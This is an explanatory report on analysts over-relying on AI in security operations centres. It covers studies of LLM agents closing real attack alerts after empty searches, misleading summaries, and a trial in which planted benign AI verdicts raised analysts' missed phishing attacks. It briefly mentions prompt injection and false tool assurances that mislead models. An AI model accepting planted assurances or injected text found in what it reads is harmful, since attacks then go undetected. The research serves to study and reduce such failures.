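# Over-reliance on AI in security analysis: how evidence gets missed under time pressure, and how review, training and rules reduce the risk

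## How AI is used in security monitoring, and what over-reliance means

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations staff their own, and others hire an outside firm. Most of the work starts with an alert, a notice from a detection tool that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. SOCs now use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to explain alerts and judge whether they point to a real attack. Some teams also use them to investigate alerts.

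Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output when the available evidence would have shown the error. The more serious error in a SOC is a missed attack (a false negative), where someone judges a real attack benign. A false alarm (a false positive), where someone judges harmless activity malicious, wastes time and can interrupt business, but someone at least looks at the activity.

### One alert, from detection to closure

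Suppose that at two in the morning a laptop in a finance department runs a long, garbled command in PowerShell, the scripting tool that comes with Windows. Monitoring software on the laptop matches the command to one of its detection rules and raises an alert. The alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), the searchable store of the organisation's security logs and alerts, where it waits in a queue.

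Analysts work through that queue in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 takes the first look, Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for attackers. The first look is called triage, and in it the Tier 1 analyst either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for investigation.

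The alert alone is seldom enough for a decision. The analyst also needs context, which is information outside the alert that helps explain it, such as what the machine is for, what is normal there and what else happened around that time. For example, the analyst may need to know whether the IT department runs scripts on finance laptops at night, or whether the same account logged in from an unusual place an hour earlier. This information is spread across different systems. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually close view of this step, because two of the researchers joined a university's SOC as Tier 1 analysts during a fourteen-month study. They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another, and only a small fraction of the time making the judgement itself.

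If the command turns out to be an administrator's update script, the analyst writes a short report and closes the alert. Nearly all alerts correctly end this way. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. At that rate, an alert checker that wrongly flags just 1% of harmless alerts will produce about 100 false alarms for every real attack. A checker that closed every alert as benign would be right 99.99% of the time, but its recall, the share of real attacks it catches, would be zero. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a SOC, or its AI, is missing attacks.

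Little in the ordinary workflow brings a closed alert back, so a wrong closure looks the same as a right one, at least until the attacker triggers another detection rule or somebody finds the files encrypted. The security vendor Intezer argues similarly in *Alert fatigue is costing you* that when teams skip alerts because a tool marked them low-severity, the misses never lead to better detection because nobody investigates them.

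Checking alerts a second time can uncover missed threats. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) reports on 82,000 alerts that led to a scan of the affected machine's memory. The scans found 2,600 active infections, and in 51% of those cases the machine's own protection software had already marked the threat as mitigated. These figures come from a vendor, and software rather than analysts made the mistaken closures. Still, they are a reason to treat a closed alert as a record of a decision, not as proof that the threat is gone.

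### The workload that makes AI attractive

Security teams usually receive more alerts than they can handle. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, which the research firm ViB ran for Prophet Security, a company that sells AI for investigating alerts. The median organisation received roughly 100 alerts a day, and the median investigation took about 45 minutes. Investigating every alert for that long would take about 75 hours of work a day, or more than nine eight-hour shifts, and 35% of the SOCs in the survey had fewer than ten full-time analysts.

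As a result, the average organisation in that survey left 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. Other surveys give much higher figures. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) gives 40% from Prophet Security's own survey a year earlier. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* gives 55% from a survey by Dropzone AI, which also sells AI investigation, and adds that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. The Dutch outlet Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn* gives 63% from a survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software.

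| Sponsor | Published | Respondents | Alerts per day | Alerts not investigated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security | 2025 | nearly 300 | 960 (mean) | 40% | Kohgadai |
| Vectra AI | 2026 | 1,450 | 2,992 (mean) | 63% ("unaddressed") | Techzine |
| Prophet Security | 2026 | 250 | about 100 (median), near 1,000 (mean) | 28% (mean), 22% (median) | Kohgadai |
| Dropzone AI | 2026 | not given | not given | 55% ("never investigated or validated") | ITPro |

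Averaging these figures would be a mistake because the surveys asked about different things. An alert that a tool closed by rule might count as "addressed" in one and "uninvestigated" in another. Respondents estimated their own figures, and the daily alert counts differ so much that the respondents probably work in different kinds of organisation or define alerts differently. The drop from 40% to 28% between Prophet Security's two surveys may only reflect a change in who answered. Every sponsor in the table also sells something that a large backlog makes more appealing.

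*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts. In Prophet Security's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning that it risked customer data, downtime or disruption to the business. A fair assessment of AI's mistakes has to take these missed alerts into account, because many alerts would not be reviewed at all without AI.

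### Summaries, verdicts and agents

AI help comes in three forms, which differ in how much of the looking the analyst still does.

The lightest use of AI is to summarize. The analyst pastes in a PowerShell command, or clicks on a group of related alerts, and the AI restates it in plain language. The analyst still makes the decision, but the summary can leave out the one event that mattered.

An AI verdict is a judgement that an alert or email is malicious or benign, usually with reasons. The analyst can agree, disagree or go back to the logs, and agreeing is the quickest.

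An agent also does the searching. Banstola and colleagues built one for the university SOC. Given a ticket number, it reads the alert, looks up the outside address in reputation services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted the address, traces that machine to its owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The model chooses what to look up at each step. The agent has read-only access, and an analyst must close the ticket. In Prophet Security's 2026 survey, 57% of AI users required a person to review every verdict before closure, which implies that the rest closed at least some alerts without that review.

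*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that vendors increasingly market autonomous AI for SOCs, while evidence on how practitioners use such tools remains limited. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents, told ITPro that a chatbot works only while a person is asking it questions, so human capacity still sets the limit. He gave this as the reason British firms in his company's survey had the highest adoption of AI and the lowest coverage of investigations. Candon has a commercial interest in agents, but his reasoning holds. It also implies that the more capacity a SOC gains from AI, the less of the evidence its analysts see for themselves.

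### What analysts ask for

The best record of analysts using a chatbot comes from eSentire, which monitors other companies' networks. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The largest group of queries, 31%, concerned commands, typically what a command does. Another 22% were requests for help with wording, such as tidying an incident description, and 11% concerned code and scripts. Analysts asked for a verdict in only about 4% of all queries. Among the queries about commands, the share was 3%, and those requests came from just seven analysts.

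Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and context and prefer to make the decision themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a statement from the Australian science agency that took part in the research, reaches the same conclusion. That may be right, but the study's set-up could also explain how analysts used the model. The model had no connection to the internet or to any SOC system, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It had only the fragment an analyst pasted in, so asking it whether an alert was malicious would have made little sense.

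When GPT-4 explained a command, it often inferred the intent behind it and pointed out suspicious behaviour. An analyst who asked only what a command did could therefore still get a partial judgement on whether it was malicious. The researchers categorised the questions but not the answers, and they did not measure whether the answers were accurate or the investigations correct. The study is good evidence of what analysts at one company asked for in 2023 and early 2024, but it does not show how far they believed the answers.

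The university agent, by contrast, offered a verdict every time. Banstola and colleagues examined 108 tickets from 2026 on which six experienced analysts had chosen to use it, though three of the six handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts reused some or all of the agent's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on 67%. At first glance this suggests healthy independence, and the researchers say their observations seem to ease the worry about overtrust. They also describe an analyst who asked where a suspicious web domain had come from and found that the agent had invented it.

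When analysts disagreed with the agent, they almost always took a less serious view of the alert. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. It called 30 malicious, and analysts closed seven of those as benign. Analysts took a more serious view than the agent on only two tickets. The study's counts imply that analysts agreed with the agent on all 38 tickets it called benign. Any attack missed because of the agent would be among those 38. Most alerts are harmless, so there may have been none, but nobody independently checked the agent's accuracy. Still, the scepticism that the researchers observed was almost entirely about the agent's alarms rather than its benign verdicts. One of the heaviest users told them near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", using the researchers' name for the agent.

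### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's answer over contrary evidence or one's own check. It leads to omission errors, where people miss something because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow its wrong advice.

In the finance laptop example, the AI explains the PowerShell command correctly but does not mention that someone created a new administrator account on the same machine ten minutes later. Without the AI, the analyst would have searched the surrounding logs. Failing to search them because the explanation seems clear is an omission error. In a different version of the example, the AI calls the command a routine software update, but the log beside the verdict shows a download from an address that no update service uses. An analyst who closes the alert anyway makes a commission error. The two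 errors need different remedies because avoiding the first requires looking for evidence that isn't on the screen, while avoiding the second requires weighing evidence that is already there.

Automation bias is a tendency, while over-reliance occurs in a particular case, when someone accepts a wrong output even though evidence against it was available. If the laptop never sent its logs to the SIEM, a wrongly closed alert is a failure of coverage that the analyst could not have prevented by checking more carefully. A high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't prove over-reliance either, since the 38 benign verdicts at the university could all be correct.

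When an analyst accepts an AI verdict, the record looks the same whether the verdict was right or wrong. Security operations centers (SOCs) have two ways to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. In blind review, a person judges a case without first seeing the AI's verdict. The team can also place wrong AI verdicts, called seeded errors, among real ones to test whether reviewers catch them.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Telling analysts to distrust everything leads instead to under-reliance, where they reject or needlessly redo correct work. The first problem with this is wasted time. Banstola and colleagues point out that automation has no purpose if verifying a report takes more effort than working the ticket by hand. In a SOC with a backlog, analysts who recheck sound verdicts have less time for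 alerts that nobody has opened.

Analysts can also miss an attack by relying on AI too little. In the seven university tickets where the agent said malicious and the analyst said benign, the researchers found one clear error by the agent and six judgement calls. If the agent was right on any of those six, the analyst missed an attack by distrusting it. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people looked for phishing emails and intrusions first alone and then with an AI assistant. The study notes that poorly calibrated confidence can lead to over-reliance or to missed opportunities for correction.

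### What practitioners worry about

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or chief information security officers, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. All had used language models. In interviews that averaged 79 minutes, each participant listed possible uses for AI, rated their impact and feasibility, drew a flowchart of an ideal workflow and then argued against it. Participants rated report writing as both valuable and feasible, and incident analysis as valuable but not yet feasible. A majority preferred AI to assist with triage rather than automate it.

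The researchers then presented five risks: hallucinations (inaccurate or invented output), bias, model drift (performance that decays as conditions change), data leakage and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it leads to missed attacks. "You don't get a second chance to patch the mistake," one security chief said. The ranking excludes attacks on the AI itself, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. The researchers had not listed these attacks, but many participants raised them unprompted.

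Most participants blamed people more than software, and Thurner and colleagues sort the explanations into seven human factors. Analysts who lack expertise trust automated suggestions more than senior colleagues do. Burnout and fatigue leave analysts less energy for critical thought, and under time pressure they use the AI's answer as a shortcut. Two factors grow with use. With familiarization, analysts gradually lose the ability to check independently, and with normalization, they slowly come to accept the output uncritically as their trust builds. Presentation bias arises because a model can give coherent reasons for a wrong conclusion. Finally, analysts who share a decision with an AI system feel less personally accountable for it, which the study calls identification.

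These don't all have the same remedy. A course might help with expertise, but it won't shorten the queue. Participants' views on who should use the tools also conflict. They thought AI was most helpful to junior staff, but some argued that only experts can reliably spot its errors.

Earlier studies of SOCs mostly found analysts exhausted by false alarms, but in this study the concern had shifted to missed attacks. One security chief's SOC already used a language model to triage alerts about accounts logging in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most participants wanted AI to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That is sensible for a single alert, but across thousands it recreates the backlog that the AI was supposed to reduce. One analyst disagreed about automated responses, arguing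 that acting late is the greater danger because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

Much of this is prediction. Thurner and colleagues labelled each claim as experience-based or envisioned, and two of the most vivid claims were envisioned. One was a SOC manager's description of how people skip one review because it is easier, then another, until the AI is making decisions that nobody notices. The other was a warning that a generation of analysts will lose the skill to work unaided. There is less direct evidence, which comes from a few practitioners who admitted that they do not always verify AI output. All of the evidence is self-reported by volunteers, mostly in Western Europe, who may have overstated how carefully they check. If so, over-reliance is more common than the interviews suggest, but measuring how common it is would require experiments with alerts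 whose true answers the researchers know.

Almost every participant brought up retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with relevant documents before it answers, as a way to give the AI the context it lacks, but only one mentioned using it in practice. Many were still very willing to adopt AI because they saw attackers and competitors adopting it.

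## Checking what evidence the AI examined

An AI's verdict can only be as good as the evidence it examined. The AI explains its verdict by describing what it found, and it rarely mentions a log it couldn't open or a time period it didn't search. An analyst therefore has to check what the AI examined before judging its reasoning.

Evidence goes missing in four main ways. In some SOCs, nobody has connected the data. A security engineer told Thurner and colleagues that many customers own security products that work badly together, are not properly configured or have not even been deployed, and that giving a language model access to them is a significant challenge. In other cases, the data is in the SIEM, but the AI searches for the wrong term, on only one machine, or over too short a period. An AI can also read every relevant log but lack information about what is normal in that organisation.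 Finally, a summary can leave out a decisive detail that the AI had.

An analyst can fix some of these gaps quickly. Widening a narrow search takes a few minutes, and a detail missing from the summary is still in the ticket. Connecting a data source or giving the AI missing local knowledge takes longer, and until someone does so, the AI is likely to repeat the error on similar alerts.

### Knowing what is normal

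A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues in an interview that a language model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information showing that these were scheduled.

That mistake only wasted time, but the same missing information can lead the AI to close an alert about a real theft. If it treats large encrypted transfers at night as backups, an intruder copying the customer database at two in the morning will look routine. To tell the two apart, the AI needs to have information on which server runs the backup, at what time and to which address. Without those facts, it can only choose the explanation that the alert resembles more.

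Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, measured both missed threats and false alarms on real alerts from a large company's SOC. One set held 100 alerts about Windows password hashes, the scrambled passwords that attackers steal and reuse. Analysts had judged eight of the alerts to be threats. Without guidance about the company, the model Kimi-K2.6 missed 29% of the threats, averaged over three runs. It classified only 22% of all the alerts correctly, which implies roughly 76 false alarms among the 92 harmless ones. Eight threats are too few for a precise miss rate. Still, telling this model to flag more alerts would hardly have helped, since it already flagged most of them and missed threats anyway.

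The study's remedy is a written guide to the company's own practice. A model drafts the guide from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them, then revises it in rounds that focus on the alerts it got wrong. The system accepts a guide only if using it leads to no missed threats among the 100 alerts. If no guide passes, every alert goes to a person. With these guides, Kimi-K2.6 missed no threats in any of four sets of alerts, and its accuracy on the password-hash alerts rose to 98%.

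The model had written the guides from those same alerts. Chen and colleagues also tried guides on later alerts, using another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Recall stayed at 100% in three of the four sets and fell to 81% in the fourth, which concerned suspicious programs running on machines. Without a guide, DeepSeek had caught 77% of the threats in that set. Two rival methods, which tuned their guidance for overall accuracy rather than for catching every threat, caught only 58% and 49%. Teaching an AI what is normal can therefore make it miss more attacks if the guidance fits past alerts too closely. The true figures could be worse, because the study treated the analysts' decisions as correct, so an attack they had wrongly closed would count as harmless.

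### Five ways to investigate the same alert

Local knowledge doesn't help if the AI never finds the relevant log entries. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test of how well AI agents search. The test replays four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. The agent starts with one alert and can run four kinds of search and look up a list of machines. It decides what to look for and when to stop, then closes or escalates the alert. The correct answer stays hidden until the end.

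The main comparison used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were part of an attack. Almost all of those came from an intruder probing a web server, with 126 from guessing folder names and 94 from scanning WordPress, a common website program, for weaknesses. Three more came from scans for other services, and two from the intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine.

Every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 of April 2025, and differed only in how it organised the investigation.

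| Method | How the agent investigates | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | about half |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it | about half |
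| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 70.2% |

The simplest method did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed far more attacks.

The five methods used the same logs and search tools. All five missed 26 of the 225 attacks, but at least one method escalated each of the other 199. An analyst who accepted a wrong closure of one of those 199 would usually have had access to evidence that the agent hadn't found or hadn't understood.

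### What the agents did before closing an alert

Tsegai and colleagues kept a full record of all 6,235 investigations, so they could see what came before each mistake. The clearest pattern was that the AI closed attack alerts far more often when every search came back empty. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts in those cases, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The corresponding figures were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt.

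An empty search result means only that nothing matched one search term, on one machine, in one window of time, so it's weak evidence that nothing happened. The agents treated empty results as a reason to close alerts, and more searching could lead them to miss more attacks. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

Some attacks leave fewer traces and would be harder to catch anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that empty results caused the closures. But comparing Direct-Prompt with ReAct suggests that the searches mattered. On the 120 attack alerts where both found some records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79, a similar number, but ReAct ended up with no records far more often.

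Closing an alert after an empty search also looks sensible in day-to-day work, because most alerts are harmless. Across the five methods, this habit produced 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. A SOC that saw only the overall success rate might never notice the missed attacks.

Asking the agent to check its own work did more harm than good. Self-Refine reversed 95 decisions, of which 16 had been wrong and 79 had been right. Most of the new errors were false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of the 95 reversals, the agent had reread the same evidence and found no new record. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 right ones. Its errors were more dangerous because the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67 after review.

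Four of the five agents also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches with results before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation. Closures should rest on more evidence than escalations, because a SOC reviews escalated alerts again but usually not closed ones.

### AIDA, a stricter way to close

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a new agent, AIDA, to address these failures. It divides the work among four parts that share a running record. Each part can add to the record but not overwrite it.

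1. The Strategist chooses what to search for, and the Executor, which is ordinary software with no language model, runs the search. The Executor records whether the search found something, found nothing or failed. The Strategist gets up to five searches in a round.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the entries in the record that support it.
3. The Adversary reads the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict, or if it can name something missing that might change it.
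4. The Judge weighs both sides. Escalation requires concrete evidence of an attack. Closure requires positive evidence of a harmless explanation, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. If important evidence is missing, the Judge names it and orders another round, up to a limit of three.

One alert was for a successful email login. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account from one internal address within three minutes and called it an attack because the timing looked automated. The Adversary pointed out that the record showed no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

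On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts. It ran an average of 4.79 searches before closing an alert, compared with 2.27 before escalating one. An investigation took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The debate between the parts doesn't seem to be what reduced the misses. All 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist, it corrected a false alarm, not a missed attack. With GPT-4.1, it never ordered a second round. In a smaller trial on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of the 54 attacks, as many as the full system. Adding the Adversary and the Judge cut false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as much text. Removing only the Adversary made no statistically significant difference.

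The Strategist's written instructions are a more likely explanation. They describe closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision, tell the agent to try other terms and time windows when a search finds little, and warn that finding no related events doesn't make an alert harmless. The researchers didn't test the instructions separately, so this is an inference. If it's right, a SOC could get much of the benefit just by writing similar instructions.

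The test was also easier for AIDA than a real SOC would be. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from elsewhere. The share of alerts sent to analysts, 18.4%, was that low only because 18.0% of the alerts were attacks. AIDA raised about 12 false alarms on 1,022 harmless alerts, and where attacks are rare, such false alarms would make up most of what analysts received.

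The main comparison used a single attack scenario. AIDA was also tested on a second scenario, with 337 alerts and more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, but the five simpler methods were not. AIDA caught 95% of the attack alerts in the second scenario, missing one. For the missed alert, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long sweep of guesses, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge then agreed with the Strategist's verdict based on the same narrow result. A second review of the same evidence can catch bad reasoning, but it can't make up for a search that was too narrow.

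### Results from newer models

Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on five open-weight models, which anyone can download. On the 300-alert trial, the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, Gemma4 31B caught every attack but raised about 31 false alarms, and GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attacks. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1, but Tsegai and colleagues didn't rerun the five simpler methods on any newer model, so we don't know whether a 2026 model would still close alerts after empty searches.

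The company alerts in *REFINE* come closest to answering this. Across four sets of alerts, Kimi-K2.6 without guidance caught every phishing threat, 90% of threats involving suspicious programs, 71% of those involving password hashes and 67% of those involving machines contacting an attacker's server. The last two sets held only eight and nine threats, respectively. The company's data couldn't leave its own systems, which ruled out the leading closed models.

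Other tests suggest that newer models interpret evidence better than they find it. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, asked models questions about security incidents. On questions about how malicious code ran, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored over 80%, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored below 65%. There was less progress on questions about how the attacker first got in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71% and GPT-5 scored 67%, compared with 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 57% for GPT-4o.

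Scores are far lower when the model has to search without an alert to start from. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave agents a database of raw Windows logs and asked for the exact time of every malicious event. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events. A later account, Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, describes a run with 11 models, each limited to 50 searches through at least 75,000 log records. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the malicious events for every type of attacker behaviour, and none did.

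Simbian, the company behind this test, sells security software. The task is also much harder than triage, because an analyst can escalate an alert after finding one suspicious event, without finding the other several hundred. But the result is consistent with *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which found that advanced multi-agent systems still struggle to reconstruct whole attacks from long logs.

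### Details that summaries leave out

An AI can leave out important evidence even when it has the full record. The best study of this is Google's *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), in which a model summarised 50 closed incidents. The model received the whole investigation record except the final summary. Analysts then compared each AI summary with the one a colleague had written at the time.

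The analysts said that the AI summary lacked important details in 35% of 211 comparisons, and in 62% of those for malware incidents. They found factual errors in 42%. Some of these errors would mislead anyone deciding whether an incident was over. One summary implied that the software had blocked a piece of malware before it ran, when the first stage had run and only the second had failed. Another listed a case as closed because no action was needed, when the team had closed it for lack of supporting data.

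The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old, and the prompt asked for two or three sentences without technical words, so some omissions were inevitable. Human summaries had gaps too, and analysts praised the AI version for being more complete in 41% of comparisons. Kramer and colleagues also let analysts edit the AI drafts, and two other analysts preferred the edited versions to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons. A summary is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who will read the ticket, but a poor substitute for reading it.

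An earlier study of longer documents, *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025), found similar gaps. It tested how well three models from 2024 could extract key facts from 350 reports on hacking groups, which averaged about 3,000 words. The models missed 10–13% of the software vulnerabilities that the attackers had used and 17–26% of the attack methods. They also failed to identify 23–28% of the campaigns, where a correct answer needed both the group's name and the start date. Adding examples to the prompt helped little. These figures are out of date for current models, but Mezzi and colleagues' explanation still makes sense. Long reports also mention other groups and attacks, which a model can confuse with the report's main subject.

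### Assurances from other tools

Much of what an AI reads in a SOC comes from other software. An alert may include a note that the antivirus has blocked the file, or that an outside address has a clean reputation. If the note is wrong and the AI accepts it without checking, the AI repeats the mistake and adds a new explanation for it.

The evidence here comes from AI systems that look for security flaws in code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested eleven model configurations on pairs of functions, one with a flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The models also received notes from an automatic code checker, some of them deliberately false. A false assurance stated that the flawed code had the safety check it lacked, and a false alarm stated that the fixed code was missing its check.

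False assurances cut the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models tended to look for a check, and found it, after reading that it was missing, but they mostly didn't look after reading that the code was safe.

Nobody has run the same experiment on SOC alerts, but the same error could happen there. In the memory scans reported by The Hacker News, protection software had marked the threat as mitigated in about half of the active infections. An AI that accepted that label without checking further would have closed all of those cases.

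Liu and Gao also tried to fix the problem. Their best prompt wording, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed on new code. That's a reason not to rely too heavily on AIDA's instructions either. Checking each note against the code in a separate step worked better. It recovered 12 points for one model, though the gain for a second was half as large and not statistically significant. A SOC can do the same by looking up the event behind the assurance. If the antivirus reports that it blocked a file, an analyst can check whether the file ran first and whether anything else started afterwards.

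### Checking one closure

Suppose an alert reports a file server sending 40 gigabytes of encrypted data to an outside address at 01:30. The AI closes the alert, explaining that the transfer is consistent with a nightly backup and that it found no related suspicious activity. Its record lists three searches. The firewall log from 01:00 to 02:00 showed the transfer, a search for other alerts on the server in that hour found none, and a reputation service had no reports about the address.

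| Question | What the AI's record shows | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| What did the AI search? | The firewall log, other alerts and the address's reputation | Opens the backup system's job log and the server's login records, which the AI skipped |
| Over what period? | One hour | Looks at logins over the previous day, and at the same hour on earlier nights |
| What came back empty? | Other alerts and reputation reports | Searches for a routine event that must be there, to confirm that the server's logs reach the SIEM |
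| What positive evidence shows that the activity is harmless? | Only a resemblance to a backup | Looks for a backup job with the same start time, size and destination |
| What would change the verdict? | Nothing stated | Writes it down before looking: no matching job, an unfamiliar destination or an unusual login beforehand |

Nothing in the AI's record distinguishes a backup from a theft, though its explanation is plausible. The address's clean reputation adds little, since an attacker can use an address that nobody has reported yet. The backup log could show whether the transfer was a backup. If it lists a 40-gigabyte job that started at 01:30 and went to that address, and the logins look normal, the analyst can close the alert and note the job number. If the backup ran at 23:00 and went somewhere else, the analyst should escalate the alert immediately. Attackers can influence what an AI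 reads, so the analyst should read the log directly rather than rely on the AI's description of it.

When the analyst can't reach the backup log, they can only honestly report "not enough evidence", and the SOC has to decide where such alerts go. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system that divides the work among several agents and raised fewer false alarms than a single agent. But it classes alerts with "insufficient evidence" as needing no action, along with alerts that have a harmless explanation. A SOC that does this will close alerts because nobody could find out what happened.

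Nobody can go through the whole table for every alert, but if the agent logs its searches, software can check all of its closures for the warning signs. It can count the alerts that the agent closed after every search failed or returned nothing, and the closures that cite no positive evidence. It can also compare the number of searches that returned results before closures with the number before escalations. If the number is lower for closures, the agent is doing what ReAct did, and the SOC should reopen a sample of them and run wider searches.

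## Judging an AI verdict without deferring to it

An AI can retrieve all the relevant evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. The analyst then sees both the signs of an attack and a plausible explanation of why there isn't one. A Microsoft trial measured how often analysts accept such an explanation.

### How the phishing trial worked

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft staff had reported, of which experts had classified 82 as harmless and 11 as malicious. 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged whether 25 emails were malicious and couldn't go back to change an answer. For every email, they had a folder with screenshots of the message and the pages it linked to, the raw text, and safe copies of any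 attachments.

Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups:

- 52 analysts worked without AI and saw the emails in random order.
- 56 analysts saw the AI's verdict on each email and could open a file with its explanation. The emails that the AI called malicious came first. Bono told this group that about 80% of the AI's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct.
- 59 analysts saw the emails in the AI's order but had no verdicts or explanations, and nobody told them about the AI.

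The AI had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted some errors. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to benign and attached an explanation that the AI had written for a similar harmless one. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a real one. Each queue held one missed attack, one false alarm and 23 correct verdicts. The analysts earned more for speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email counted four times as much as correctly identifying a harmless one.

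### When the AI called a malicious email harmless

When the AI wrongly called a malicious email benign, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the analysts without AI.

| Email | AI verdict | Analysts wrong without AI | Analysts wrong with AI verdict | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 18% | 12% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Benign (correct) | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
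| Malicious | Benign (planted error) | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |

If the AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand trials (p = 0.001). Both groups had the same folders, and most analysts without AI found the attack in them. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the evidence against the verdict was available.

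The percentages correspond to 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. With groups this small, the true gap could be from about 12 to 46 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

When the AI wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict made the same mistake, compared with 48% of those without AI. These emails evidently looked suspicious even without the AI's verdict. The six-point difference could easily be chance, but its margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the trial can't rule out that analysts also deferred to malicious verdicts to some extent.

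### Why average accuracy still rose

Overall, the analysts who saw the verdicts did much better. Combining the error rates above with the number of each kind of email gives roughly these results for one analyst's queue:

| For 25 emails | Without AI | With AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 17.0 | 20.9 |
| False alarms, out of 20 harmless emails | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Missed attacks, out of 5 malicious emails | 0.9 | 0.9 |
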